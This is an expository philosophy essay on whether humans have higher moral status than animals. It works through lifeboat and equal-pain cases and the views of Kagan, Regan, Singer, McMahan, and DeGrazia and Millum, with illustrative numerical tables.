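# What lifeboat and tradeoff intuitions show about whether humans have a higher moral status than animals

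## What are these cases, and what could they be evidence for?

A being's moral status is how, and how much, it counts in moral decisions. Most people believe that animals count for something and that humans count for more. Philosophers who write on animal ethics disagree about whether humans count for more, and much of their evidence consists of judgments about imaginary choices. In one, a human and a mouse are drowning, and a rescuer can reach only one of them. In another, a human and a mouse are about to suffer pain of the same intensity and duration, with the same after-effects, and a bystander has one dose of painkiller that would work on either.

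Most people would pull the human out of the water, but it is harder to decide whether the human or the mouse should get the painkiller. The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan, whose book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) defends ranking humans above animals, asks readers to suppose that a person and an animal both need help and would gain equally from it. He is "inclined to judge" that helping the person would be better, according to Brouwer and van der Deijl's (2020) review of the book, *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* Other philosophers think that the mouse has an equally good claim to the painkiller.

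A choice about whose life to save is a lifeboat case, and the choice about the painkiller is an equal-pain case. Both are types of tradeoff case, in which we weigh one individual's loss against another's gain.

### Standing, status and stake

A being has moral standing, in Kagan's definition, if "it counts, morally speaking, in its own right". Standing does not come in degrees. A car has none, so someone who wrecks it may wrong its owner but does not wrong the car. DeGrazia and Millum, in *Moral Status*, argue by elimination that animals do have standing. Suppose that someone beats a wild bird to death where nobody will ever find out. The beating damages no one's property and offends no one, but it is still wrong, and the remaining explanation is that it wrongs the bird.

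Kagan uses "moral status" for how a being with standing counts. Two beings could both have standing even though one has stronger rights, rights that the other lacks, or interests that weigh more. Kagan's terms therefore separate whether a mouse matters from how much it matters. But DeGrazia and Millum use "moral status" for what Kagan calls standing. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does too, so it uses "full moral status" for the top of the scale.

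Sentience and agency are rival candidates for the basis of standing. Sentience is the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Agency, in Kagan's broad sense, is "having various preferences and desires and acting on them". Kagan thinks agency could give a being standing even if it felt nothing, and his example is HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that if desires are only dispositions to behave in certain ways, a thermostat may have them too. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, defines agency as the capacity for intentional action and argues that any being with sentience or agency has both. The choice between these accounts matters little for the drowning mouse. DeGrazia and Millum call the evidence that mammals and birds are sentient overwhelming, and a mouse also wants things and acts to get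 them.

Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. A stake is the amount of welfare an individual would gain or lose from a particular choice, and the same treatment can involve very different stakes for different individuals. DeGrazia and Millum compare a healthy adult human and a healthy cat who are permanently confined to a house and would like to go out. Confinement harms both, but it ordinarily harms the human more because it cuts a human off from plans, projects and relationships that a cat does not have. One can therefore object more strongly to imprisoning humans than to keeping cats indoors without thinking that a cat's interests count for less than equal human interests.

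### Two views that both save the human

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book, Kagan coins the name *unitarianism* for the view that there is only one moral status, shared by people and animals. He avoids "egalitarianism" because it already refers to theories about the equal distribution of welfare. Unitarians give similar interests equal weight, whoever has them. Their slogan is "Pain is pain", which Kagan traces to the philosopher Peter Singer among others. Unitarians can disagree on most other questions in ethics. For example, a utilitarian unitarian wants the greatest balance of pleasure over pain and counts a mouse's pleasures and pains in full. A unitarian who believes in a right not to be harmed, even when the harm would do more good than bad overall, extends that right to innocent animals.

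On the hierarchical view, animals have standing but a lower status than people, and some animals have a lower status than others. Kagan thinks this is roughly what common sense accepts, though he hesitates to say so because some people apparently think that animals have no standing at all. Unitarians and hierarchy theorists both hold that animals, including mice, have standing, so those people belong to neither camp.

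Unitarians and hierarchy theorists also agree about whom to pull out of the water. Unitarians save the human because, on their account, the human has more welfare to lose by dying (whether a human life does contain more of value is a separate question). Suppose the human's stake in the rescue is 1,000 units of welfare and the mouse's is 5. A unitarian compares 1,000 with 5. A hierarchy theorist first multiplies each stake by a status weight, which is 1 for an ordinary human adult and, say, 0.1 for a mouse, and so compares 1,000 with 0.5. Both save the human, the hierarchy theorist by a wider margin. Now suppose the human and the mouse each face 10 units of pain, and there is only enough painkiller for one. The unitarian compares 10 with 10 and has no reason to favor either, while the hierarchy theorist compares 10 with 1 and gives the painkiller to the human.

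So a strong reason to save one being rather than another is poor evidence of higher status. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point with a human and a rabbit. If death is much worse for the human, that alone can account for the stronger reason to save the human, even if their status is the same. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher, believes that some beings have higher status than others, but he also holds that death is not very bad for most animals, which already explains why we should save the human. His claim that status affects how much suffering matters therefore needs other support, and *Suffering and Moral Status* (McMahan 2021) constructs a separate example for it.

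### Four explanations of the preference

Why, then, do people favour the human? At least four explanations are available, and several may be true of the same person at once.

People may favor the human only because the human has more at stake. A case in which the human and the animal would feel equal pain tests this, because a preference based only on unequal stakes should disappear when the stakes are equal.

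The human may have a higher status. Kagan thinks status depends mainly on an individual's psychological capacities. He imagines a "supervitamin" that has turned a golden retriever into a person who discusses plans for next summer and writes poetry. If this kind of status explains the preference for the human, the preference should vanish when that dog takes the mouse's place and has as much at stake as the human.

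People may also favor humans in these cases out of loyalty to their own kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a child's moral status gives everyone a reason not to kill the child, and the parent has a second reason because of their relationship. Partiality means giving extra weight to those one is related to, and it doesn't require that they matter more from an impartial standpoint. Reasons based on moral status apply to every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian. If loyalty is the whole explanation, a Martian with no ties to Earth who held the painkiller would have no reason to favor the human.

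The last candidate is prejudice, specifically speciesism, which means giving a being more or less weight merely because of its species. Its critics put it in the same class as racial prejudice. We can isolate it by having the Martian choose between a human and the poetry-writing retriever when both are in equal pain. Anyone who insists that the Martian must help the human is going by species alone.

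Someone who favours the human in an equal-pain case, and truly imagines the two pains as equal, must have some reason besides the stakes. That reason could be a belief that humans have higher status, but loyalty or prejudice would lead to the same choice. A firm preference for relieving the human is therefore evidence for the hierarchical view only to the extent that one can set loyalty and prejudice aside. The lifeboat verdict is even weaker evidence, since the difference in stakes may explain all of it.

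### How philosophers weigh intuitions

Philosophers call such verdicts intuitions. On the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours in *Intuition* (2012), an intuition is a mental state in which a proposition seems true, in the way that it seems true to most people that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong. Seeming true is different from being believed. In the Müller-Lyer illusion one line goes on looking longer than another even to someone who has measured both and knows that they are equal, and a moral claim can keep its appeal in the same way after a person has rejected it. Kagan himself suggested in 1989 that some moral intuitions might be illusions of this kind. A unitarian can thus admit that the human's pain seems to matter more and deny that it does. (Not everyone accepts the distinction. For the philosopher David Lewis intuitions were simply opinions.)

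Philosophers use intuitions about cases as counterexamples to general theories. In the standard example, a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being, implies that the surgeon ought to do it. Almost no one can believe that, and many philosophers count this against the theory. The equal-pain case threatens unitarianism in the same way, because unitarians must be indifferent between the human and the mouse, which seems wrong to many people.

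A counterexample doesn't have to refute a principle, because one can give up the intuition instead. The usual method for deciding between them goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with moral judgments, looks for principles that would fit and explain them, and revises one or the other where they conflict, until they agree. In the form Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and whatever else she has reason to believe about the world. Any judgment can be revised. Philosophers call it "biting the bullet" when someone keeps a principle and gives up a judgment that conflicts with it.

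Kagan's defence of hierarchy follows this pattern. He argues that the features that give a being standing come in degrees, so unless something prevents it, we would expect beings with more of them to count for more. But he also tests this conclusion against cases, and he doubts that any position in animal ethics will be comfortable in all of them. His own position implies that humans with very severe cognitive impairments have a lower status than other people. He grants that most of us would find this hard to accept, but he accepts it because he finds the alternatives, including unitarianism, even less plausible. DeGrazia and Millum instead reject the popular belief that humans matter more. They keep the principle of equal weight because they can find no difference between a person and a cat that would make the same amount of suffering matter less in the cat.

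The two sides disagree about how far to trust the judgments they begin with. Rawls wanted to admit only *considered* judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. Humans who compare humans with mice have trouble meeting that last condition. DeGrazia and Millum call this a conflict of interest, because the people who judge that animals have a lower status are the people who eat them and experiment on them. The worry is that a lifetime of convenient assumptions has shaped a reader's verdict about an imaginary mouse, even though the reader gains nothing from that particular verdict.

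Kagan doesn't want to defend those assumptions. He calls the present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", and he writes that he defends hierarchy with considerable misgivings because he fears that readers will take it as an excuse for that treatment. It would be a bad excuse, since even at a tenth of the human weight, an animal's prolonged agony can easily outweigh the pleasure a person takes in a meal. He and the unitarians disagree about how much animals count, but both think that current practice gives animals' interests far too little weight. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, uses this agreement to argue against him. If Kagan thinks that people treat animals monstrously, he presumably also thinks that people tend to discount animals' interests more than they should, and that tendency may help explain why a human pain seems to matter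 more than an equal pain in a mouse.

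## Does saving the human in the lifeboat show that humans have higher status?

Tom Regan, an American philosopher who argued for animal rights, published the best-known lifeboat case in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). Four normal adult humans and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four, and all five will die unless one goes overboard. Futility Closet's *Decision Time* (2011) reprints the passage, in which Regan specifies that all five weigh about the same and take up about the same space, so size can't settle the matter. Regan thinks the dog should go, and that the same would be true of a million dogs. Yet he also thinks that the dog and the humans have the same moral status. If he can consistently believe both, then someone can throw the dog overboard without being committed to the hierarchical view.

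### Equal individuals, unequal losses

Regan's theory is about beings he calls subjects-of-a-life, who have beliefs, desires, memories, a sense of the future and a welfare of their own. He is confident that normal mammals over a year old qualify, and he allows that other animals may too. Every subject-of-a-life has what he calls inherent value, which has no degrees and doesn't depend on how happy, talented or useful the individual is. In the preface to a new edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) says that all who have it "enjoy an equal moral status". That makes him a unitarian in Kagan's sense, though he believes in rights, whereas Peter Singer, a utilitarian, adds up welfare.

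The value of a life is a separate matter for Regan, and it depends on how much the individual would lose by dying. R. G. Frey objected that some human lives go so badly that he would not wish them on his worst enemy, and that such lives cannot be as valuable as ordinary ones. Regan agrees that lives differ in this way, but replies that Frey has confused how well a life is going with the value of the one who lives it. Abbate, in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations*, quotes Regan's example of a woman in the prime of life and her senile mother. An untimely death would harm the daughter more, but on Regan's theory that does not give the daughter a higher moral status.

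Regan has two principles for situations in which some innocent individual will suffer harm whatever anyone does. If everyone affected faces a comparable harm, his "miniride" principle (short for minimizing the overriding of rights) requires us to harm the few and spare the many. If the harms are not comparable, we should instead follow the worse-off principle and override the rights of the many when the few would otherwise be worse off than any one of the many would be. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person from death or save a thousand people from a broken finger each. The worse-off principle requires her to save the one, because death is far worse than a broken finger and no single person would suffer all thousand broken fingers.

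In the lifeboat case, Regan compares the dog with each human separately. He holds that death harms an individual by taking away opportunities for satisfaction, and he thinks no reasonable person would deny that each of the humans would lose more of these opportunities than the dog would. He concludes that the dog should be thrown overboard. Adding more dogs, even a million, would not change any of these comparisons.

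The same reasoning can favor the dog. In a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books, Regan wrote that it would not be wrong to throw a million humans overboard to save one dog, if death would harm each human less than it would harm the dog. A hierarchy theorist could not accept this so readily, because if a human's losses count for more on account of status, a human's smaller loss may outweigh a dog's larger one.

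### The charge that Regan concedes hierarchy

Regan's letter was a reply to Singer, who had reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books that January and wrote that he had "some difficulty in understanding the reasoning". Regan meant inherent value to be independent of the satisfactions in a life, but he decides who should drown entirely by the satisfactions each passenger would lose. Singer could not see what was left of the passengers' equality. He also asked whether we should drown a million dogs to save one chimpanzee, since a chimpanzee presumably has more opportunities for satisfaction than a dog, and whether we should do the same for a rhesus monkey. Singer suspected that the example persuades readers only because they already make the speciesist assumption that no amount of canine satisfaction could add up to any amount of human satisfaction.

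In *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth* (1993), Edwards uses Regan's lifeboat case to argue that humans have more inherent value than dogs. Death destroys an individual as well as that individual's future satisfactions. If everyone in the boat is equally valuable, the loss of the individual is as great when the dog dies as when a human does, and Edwards thinks that equals who cannot all survive should draw straws. Regan would sacrifice the dog without drawing straws. Edwards agrees with that verdict and concludes that Regan should give up the claim that the dog and the humans have equal inherent value. On his view, humans have more because they have the capacities that make someone a subject-of-a-life to a greater degree than dogs do.

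This argument has a gap. Drawing straws makes sense when claims to rescue are equal, but individuals with equal status can have unequal claims. If the dog and the human lose equally in one respect and the human loses more in another, the human loses more overall, and a rescuer can act on that difference without assuming that the human has higher status. A doctor with one dose of a drug gives it to the patient who would otherwise lose a leg rather than the one who would lose a toe, and nobody supposes that she thinks one patient matters more.

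Edwards is right that Regan's wording is inconsistent. In one passage Edwards quotes, Regan says that everyone in the boat has "an equal prima facie right not to be harmed" (a prima facie right is one that other considerations can override). In another, Regan says that no reasonable person would suppose the dog's right to life to be equal to the humans'. Taken literally, the second statement ranks the humans above the dog. Regan doesn't need it, because the unequal harms are enough to support his verdict.

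Daniel Kary has defended a solution that also relies on the greater value of the human's possible experiences, and *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024) argues against it. Anyone who simply adds the value of individuals to the value of their experiences will have trouble justifying the sacrifice of the million dogs, since a million individuals of equal value add up to far more than one. Regan avoids this problem by comparing individuals one at a time.

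In his 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books, he argues that the equality means no one is entitled to have a small harm to himself outweigh a larger harm to somebody else. Sparing the dog at a human's expense would give the dog's smaller loss more weight than the human's larger one. This is a good answer to Singer's main question, because equal status requires us to weigh losses by the same standard, and the dog may still lose less by that standard.

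Most of the exchange was about animal experiments. Regan wanted to abolish all harmful research on animals, and Singer asked why we may drown a dog to save people but may not experiment on one to save them. Regan answered that experimenters force animals to run risks they would not otherwise face, whereas everyone in the lifeboat is already in the same danger and nobody forced or tricked the dog aboard. Singer then imagined a new virus that kills both dogs and humans, where scientists can save some of the infected only by performing fatal experiments on others. The dogs and humans are in equal danger and nobody forced them into it, so Regan's lifeboat reasoning implies that the scientists should experiment on a dog, or even a million dogs, before they use one human. Regan's supposedly abolitionist theory would then permit more animal experiments than utilitarianism does. Singer also cited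 the philosopher Dale Jamieson's point that we don't ask whether someone fell into the water or was pushed before we pull them out.

In his 2004 preface, Regan repeats that an animal's rights have already been violated once someone brings it into a laboratory to be used for human benefit. This doesn't answer the virus case, in which the dog was dying anyway. He could answer it better with another of his claims, that experimenters treat an animal's value as if it were only its usefulness to humans. The scientists need the dog's body, whereas the people in the lifeboat need only the space and would have been just as safe if the dog had never come aboard. Many people make the same distinction among humans, which is why they object to the surgeon who kills one patient for her organs. The dispute about laboratories is therefore mainly about what we may do to an equal, and Regan could lose it without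 having to admit that humans have higher status.

### What death takes from a human and from a dog

Singer's review also gives the usual unitarian explanation of the rescue, which is that the people have a greater interest in living than the dog does, either because they would benefit more from continued life or because death would thwart their plans and hopes for the future. Kagan offers unitarians a similar explanation in his book. According to Brouwer and van der Deijl, he lists deeper relationships and more valuable knowledge among the goods that a person's life typically contains and a mouse's does not.

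On this explanation, the verdict depends on who is in the boat. Edwards quotes a version by Judith Barad-Andrade in which the four humans are cynical, friendless assembly-line workers who spend their free time watching television. The dog has puppies waiting at home, enjoys long walks and new places, and has just rescued a young friend from a burning building. Perhaps this dog has more to lose than any of the workers. If so, a unitarian should save the dog, and anyone who would still save the workers must have a reason other than how much each has to lose.

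Comparing stakes also has uncomfortable results among humans. Regan added in 2004 that rational beings can find satisfaction in thinking impartially about moral choices, which dogs can't. Abbate objects that such comparisons favor privileged people over oppressed people, who often have fewer opportunities for the "higher" satisfactions, and recommends that Regan stop comparing the value of lives. But hierarchy theorists can't use this objection against unitarians, because they too have to compare stakes before multiplying them by status weights.

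Jeff McMahan offers a further reason why death is less bad for a dog than for a human. Many philosophers measure the badness of death only by how much good life the victim loses. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, points out that on this view the worst possible death would come immediately after an individual begins to exist. If we begin to exist at conception, a zygote that dies at once would suffer a greater misfortune than a person who dies at twenty, which McMahan finds hard to believe.

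He therefore adds a second factor, the strength of the psychological connection between the individual who dies and the later self who would have enjoyed the good things. Plans, desires about the future and lasting memories strengthen this connection, which is very weak in a newborn. McMahan thinks most animals "live mostly in the present" for their whole lives, so he discounts what they lose by dying. He calls this the time-relative interest account. The discount is separate from any status weight because it concerns how bad death is for the animal, not how much the animal matters.

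Elizabeth Harman challenges the account with the example of Tommy, a horse who needs surgery. If he has it, he will suffer for two weeks and then live well for fifteen years. If he doesn't, he will have five comfortable years and then several months of horrible suffering before he dies. Harman thinks the surgery is clearly better for Tommy, but that McMahan must advise against it, since Tommy now has only a weak connection to the horse who would suffer in five years. McMahan replies that Tommy will be alive in five years whichever option we choose, and that his strong interest then in not suffering also counts. A drowned dog, however, will have no later interests, so the rescuer has to weigh only the dog's present, weak interest in its future against the human's.

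McMahan admits that his account has some implausible results. Suppose we can save a dying animal, but it will then have a few days of moderate happiness, followed by five neutral years and some weeks of intense suffering that nobody can prevent. The suffering outweighs the happiness, but it is so distant that the account can imply that we should save the animal. He thinks he can avoid or soften such results by adding a view about the ethics of causing individuals to exist. A unitarian doesn't need the account, though, because the human usually has a longer and richer life to lose even if we ignore psychological connection.

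### How many dogs would balance one human?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human in the boat would live another 40 years at 50 units of welfare a year, and the dog another 8 years at 10 units a year. The human would lose 2,000 units by dying and the dog 80. A unitarian who adds up losses will save the human over up to 24 dogs. At 25 dogs the losses are equal, and at 26 the unitarian will save the dogs.

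A hierarchy theorist who gives dogs a status weight of 0.2 counts each dog's loss as 16, so 125 dogs' losses would balance the human's. But a unitarian who accepts McMahan's account may get the same number, because if the dog's connection to its future is a fifth as strong as the human's, its loss is again 16.

| View | Each dog's loss, as counted | Dogs that balance one human |
|---|---|---|
| Unitarian who adds up losses | 80 | 25 |
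| Unitarian who also discounts for weak connection to the future (0.2) | 16 | 125 |
| Hierarchy theorist with a status weight of 0.2 and no such discount | 16 | 125 |
| Hierarchy theorist who applies both | 3.2 | 625 |
| Regan's worse-off principle | 80, never added together | no number |

With one dog in the boat, every row of the table gives the same answer, so we cannot tell from a single rescue whether someone accepts hierarchy. The number of dogs at which a person would switch to saving the dogs is more informative, but only if we also know how much she thinks each dog would lose by dying. Someone who switches at 125 dogs may think that dogs have a lower status, or may think that death is not very bad for dogs.

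One way to separate these is to replace the dogs with humans who have equally little to lose. At 50 units a year, a person with about 19 months to live would lose 80 units, the same as the dog. Suppose someone would save 26 such patients instead of one healthy person, but would not save 26 dogs instead of that person. She is then treating a loss of 80 units as less important when a dog suffers it. If she switches at 25 patients and at 125 dogs, her discount is 25/125, or 0.2. This still doesn't prove that she accepts hierarchy. The patients have strong ties to their remaining months and the dogs may not, so McMahan's discount could explain the difference, as could loyalty to humans. Comparing immediate pains instead would avoid McMahan's discount, because he holds that weak ties to the future don't make present suffering any less bad.

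Replacing the dogs with patients also challenges anyone who would let a million dogs drown. Applied strictly, the worse-off principle requires us to save one healthy person and let a million of these patients die, since each patient has much less to lose. Few people would agree to that. Someone who would sacrifice a million dogs but not a million dying patients is not following Regan's principle, and Singer's suspicion about the million dogs seems fair in that person's case.

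### Does the unitarian explanation itself lead to hierarchy?

On Elmore's reading in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less* (2022), Kagan thinks that unitarians can't explain the rescue without moving toward his own view. The argument is that unitarians avoid a tie between the drowning human and the drowning mouse by pointing to the longer and richer life the human would lose. But this seems to commit them to a standing presumption in favor of beings with richer psychological capacities, which looks like hierarchy.

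However, the presumption no longer holds when the dog has more to lose than the human. Suppose the human has only one good year left, worth 50 units, while the dog has 80 units to lose. A unitarian saves the dog. A hierarchy theorist who gives the dog's loss a weight of 0.2 compares 50 with 16 and saves the human. Since the two disagree about whom to save, the unitarian's presumption can't be the same as hierarchy.

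Kagan may not have meant to claim so much. Sebo (2021), in *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan*, finds a more modest point in the same chapter. If humans regularly have more welfare at stake than mice, a unitarian can say that humans have a "higher status" and mean only that we should favor them as a policy. Showing that talk of higher status makes sense when the stakes are unequal therefore doesn't settle which of the two views is right. Sebo, a unitarian, accepts that we should perhaps favor the human for having more at stake, but denies that we should then give the human's welfare extra weight as well. The human's richer capacities have already made the stake larger. A hierarchy theorist who also bases the status weight on those capacities counts them twice, and the rescue gives no reason to do so.

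Kagan uses the rescue in another argument. As Crummett reads him, he thinks unitarians can explain the rescue only by saying that humans are capable of far more welfare than mice. Kagan then argues that, given this gap, unitarians who care about how welfare is distributed must regard mice as very badly off and give them priority over most humans.

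## What would it mean for the same interest to count for less?

Hierarchy theorists can resist this conclusion by giving a mouse's welfare less weight than a person's. Written as a formula, weighting by status is:

moral value = status weight × stake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes utilitarians as counting the intensity and duration of everyone's pleasures and pains. Intensity and duration help determine how large the stake is. The status weight is a further factor that depends on who is in pain. For unitarians this weight is always 1, so they can leave it out.

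Without a status weight, the deaths of 25 dogs who would each lose 80 units count as much as the death of one human who would lose 2,000. If a dog's status weight is 0.3 (an invented figure), each dog's death counts as 24 units, so about 83 dogs' deaths count as much as the human's (2,000 ÷ 24). A hierarchy theorist who uses this weight would save the human over 83 dogs but not over 84.

With these stakes, the number of dogs that balance one human is 25 divided by the status weight. To justify saving one human over a million dogs, the weight would have to be below 0.000025. But the same weight applies to pain, so anyone who accepts it must also think that one person's toothache matters more than equally bad toothaches in 40,000 dogs. Kagan could hardly agree, since he thinks animals count for far more than we ordinarily acknowledge. People who would let the million dogs drown need another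 reason, such as Regan's view that losses to different individuals shouldn't be added together.

A status weight matters when the interests of individuals with different statuses compete, whether they are a dog and a human or two animals. It makes no difference when everyone affected has the same status. A vet who has time to treat either one dog or two equally sick dogs should treat the two, whether dogs have a weight of 0.3 or 1. The weight also doesn't affect whether an operation would be good for a particular dog.

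Multiplying is only one way to make animals count for less, since a lower status can also mean having fewer or weaker rights. A being's status also differs from the sum of its claims on us. Timmer points out in an analysis of degrees of moral status that a being with more rights and interests can have a lower status than one with fewer. An animal with many interests that each get little weight would be an example.

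### Two levels or a sliding scale

DeGrazia's *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree* (2008) presents two models of degrees of moral status and sets out considerations for and against them. *Moral Status*, his later chapter with Millum, argues against weighting interests unequally, whether in two levels or on a sliding scale.

On the two-level model, persons get full weight and all other sentient beings get the same lower weight. A dog and a mouse might both have a weight of 0.3. On a sliding scale, weight increases with psychological complexity, so a mouse might have 0.1, a dog 0.3 and a chimpanzee 0.6. The scale starts with the simplest sentient creatures, perhaps a crustacean or a primitive fish, and levels off at persons.

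Another possible reason to accept unequal weights is that we seem to have a duty to help needy strangers but no duty to help wild animals. DeGrazia and Millum reply that there is more need in the world than anyone can meet, so people may choose which important causes to support. Donors do nothing wrong whether they give only to humans or give to elephants.

Their main objection to unequal weights is still that no difference between a person and a cat seems relevant to how much equal suffering matters. Sentience is plainly relevant to moral standing, because a being that feels nothing can't suffer. But why would the ability to reason and plan make a person's suffering matter more?

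They also think both models are unstable. If monkeys have a higher status than turtles because they are more complex, then more complex persons should have a higher status than less complex ones, which most of us firmly reject. The two-level model avoids this by treating all persons alike. But its defenders have to explain why the difference in capacities between persons and dogs matters so much to status when the difference between dogs and mice doesn't matter at all.

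### Kagan's handful of levels

Kagan calls the difficulty about ranking persons the problem of normal variation. It doesn't trouble him much, because the differences among ordinary adults are trivial compared with the difference between a fly and a person, and he thinks we may be justified in ignoring them. But he knows that many people will dislike the idea that their neighbors have even a slightly higher status than they do, so he also offers a way to avoid that conclusion.

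He proposes that status rises in steps. Differences in capacity within a step don't affect status, and all ordinary adult humans are on the same step. He calls this limited hierarchy and expects it to have perhaps four, five or six steps. He suggests the following groups as an illustration, though he says he knows too little about animals' capacities to vouch for them.

| Level | Kagan's examples |
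|---|---|
| Persons | ordinary adult humans |
| Animals closest to being persons | great apes, dolphins, whales, squid |
| Highly intelligent animals | dogs, pigs, parrots |
| "Midlevel" animals | rabbits, cows, squirrels |
| "Lower" animals | fish, reptiles, other birds |
| Animals with the least developed minds | insects, spiders |

Kagan favors having only a few levels because of "practical realism", the view that we should choose moral rules for people as they actually are, with their limited knowledge and limited motivation. The more levels there are, the harder it is to tell where a particular animal belongs, and the more mistakes people will make, as they would with twenty levels weighted 1, 0.95, 0.9 and so on. People also can't investigate an animal's mind every time they meet one, so the best rules will normally assign status by species or by some larger biological group. Kagan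 adds that most people underestimate animals' minds so badly that they would place many animals far too low if they judged each one for themselves.

He compares this with a rule against harming innocent people. Sometimes harming someone does more good than harm, but people are bad at recognizing when, so they do better to follow the rule unless the good at stake is very large. Similarly, the rules about status should make exceptions for obvious cases. If a snake turned out to have the mind of a cat, we should give it a cat's status, just as we should give the poetry-writing retriever a person's status.

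Limited hierarchy partly answers DeGrazia and Millum. It explains how a status could cover a whole range of capacities without making an exception for humans, because every level of status does the same. The drawback is that some animals with similar minds will have different statuses. Suppose dogs have a weight of 0.6 and rabbits 0.4. A very dull dog and a very clever rabbit may have nearly the same capacities, but the dog's pain counts 1.5 times as much as the rabbit's.

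On Kagan's view, the equality of humans also depends partly on our ignorance. He accepts that there could be more levels if we were better at judging minds than he supposes, though he thinks that even two or three times as many would almost certainly leave ordinary adults on a single level. But if a cheap test could measure everyone's psychological capacities exactly, much of the case for broad levels would disappear, and defenders of human equality would need a better reason than the difficulty of telling people apart. Kagan's solution therefore won't reassure someone who believes that all persons are equal as a matter of principle.

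Practical realism could also lead to fewer levels. Kagan concedes that if people were hopeless at judging minds, the best rules might recognize only one status, in which case unitarianism would be correct. He thinks this is too pessimistic, since we can surely tell a person from a fish. The number of levels we could use reliably is largely an empirical question, and he calls his own figures conjectures.

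### What DeGrazia believes

DeGrazia does not defend unequal weights, though he has written so much about degrees of status that readers could easily think he does. When Kagan introduces the unitarian slogan "pain is pain", he cites DeGrazia's *Taking Animals Seriously* (1996) alongside Singer.

The confusion is understandable, because DeGrazia once said that humans and animals differ in status. In *The Distinction Between Equality in Moral Status and Deserving Equal Consideration* (1991), he argued that two beings can deserve equal consideration without having equal status. Equal consideration means giving the same weight to comparable interests. Interests are comparable when each individual has roughly the same amount at stake.

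In an exchange with Squadrito, DeGrazia wrote that anyone who denies differences in status must accept that we have no more reason to save a person from a lifeboat than to save a trout, and that he could not believe this. But he thought the difference in status applied mainly to life, less to freedom, and not to any other interests. On this view, a trout's life could count for less than a human's even if its pain counted as much as an equal human pain. He also thought that comparing interests could explain the judgment about the trout, and that Regan's theory implied the same difference in status where lives are at stake.

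Squadrito objected that this kind of reasoning would also rank people. White men have generally had the chance to do a greater variety of important things than women and Black people, she argued, but that doesn't give them a higher status. DeGrazia admitted he was unhappy with this implication, and replied that he recognized differences in status only where the differences in characteristics were very large. Squadrito said she would save a human over a dog, but only because she "selfishly" valued humans more. DeGrazia answered that if selfishness were the only reason, ethics would permit someone with different preferences to drown a human and save a trout.

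DeGrazia later became tentatively inclined to give up levels of status altogether. In *Moral Status*, he and Millum hold that all sentient beings deserve what they call equal consequentialist consideration. On their view, comparable interests count equally, and we may impose a smaller loss on one individual to prevent a larger loss to another unless someone's rights forbid it. To justify an experiment that would cause fifty mice moderate pain, for example, the expected benefits must outweigh all of that pain, counted in full, together with any other disadvantages, and no alternative may offer a better balance. DeGrazia and Millum think that some experiments on mice could pass this test, but that it is much harder to pass than defenders of animal research suppose.

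Persons also have rights that usually prevent others from sacrificing them for the greater good. DeGrazia and Millum base these rights on narrative identity, a person's understanding of herself as someone with a past, a future and a life story. They imagine Abe, a former rower who has just become a father and wants above all to raise a family. His country forces him to leave home and train for the Olympics. Even if the country gains more than Abe loses, it has wrecked a project he had built his life around, and rights exist to protect such projects. A creature with no memory of its past and no expectations about its future has no projects of this kind.

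Many animals fall in between. A dog that hides a bone to retrieve later has some sense of its own future. DeGrazia and Millum give such animals weaker rights, which are easier to override and whose strength increases with the animal's awareness of itself over time. Their view is therefore open to a version of their own objection to the sliding scale. If an elephant has stronger rights than a cat because it is more self-aware, one may ask why rights don't also vary in strength among persons, some of whom have a much richer sense of their own lives than others.

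### Can equal consideration go with unequal status?

If "status" means how much a being's interests count, then equal consideration and unequal status contradict each other. They are compatible if "status" means something else, and there are two obvious other meanings it could have.

In one sense, a being's moral status is the strength of our reasons to treat it well, whatever those reasons are. This is close to how DeGrazia used the word in 1991. In a lifeboat, a human has a higher status than a trout because the human has more to lose. Delon, a philosopher who discussed Kagan's book on the Effective Altruism Forum, understands status in a similar way and therefore says that even Singer has a hierarchical theory for all practical purposes. This usage is fine, but status in this sense can't justify any protection for humans beyond what their larger stakes already justify. Anyone who wants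 to justify more protection has to defend unequal consideration or find another basis for it.

DeGrazia and Millum choose rights as that basis. They say that whether their account includes differences in status depends on what the phrase means. On their account, nobody's interests get less consideration, but only some individuals have rights. Suppose scientists could prevent a great deal of suffering by causing moderate pain to either a mouse or an unwilling person, and the pain would be equally bad for both. DeGrazia and Millum assume for the sake of argument that mice have too little self-awareness for rights. They would therefore allow the experiment on the mouse but forbid it on the person, because only the person has a right that protects against it, even though the two pains count equally.

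This view isn't unitarian by Kagan's definition, because unitarians extend the same fundamental rights to everyone with standing. But it doesn't count a mouse's pain for less. If the only question were who should get a single dose of painkiller, and nobody had a special claim to it, DeGrazia and Millum would have no reason to prefer the person. A strong intuition against experimenting on people could therefore support unequal rights without supporting unequal weights.

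### Does the status weight count the same thing twice?

Sebo objects that a status weight counts the human's richer capacities twice in the rescue case. The objection may apply to other choices too, and Delon makes it against Kagan's hierarchy in general. Delon accepts that beings with a greater capacity for welfare often give us stronger reasons to protect them, but he denies that this capacity can also determine how much each unit of their welfare matters.

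A hierarchy theorist could reply by basing the status weight on something that doesn't contribute to welfare. Perhaps rationality or autonomy gives a being higher status whether or not it makes that being's life go better. Delon agrees that this avoids double counting, but he raises the same problem of relevance as DeGrazia and Millum: he doesn't see why a property should affect how we treat someone if it has nothing to do with what can harm or benefit them.

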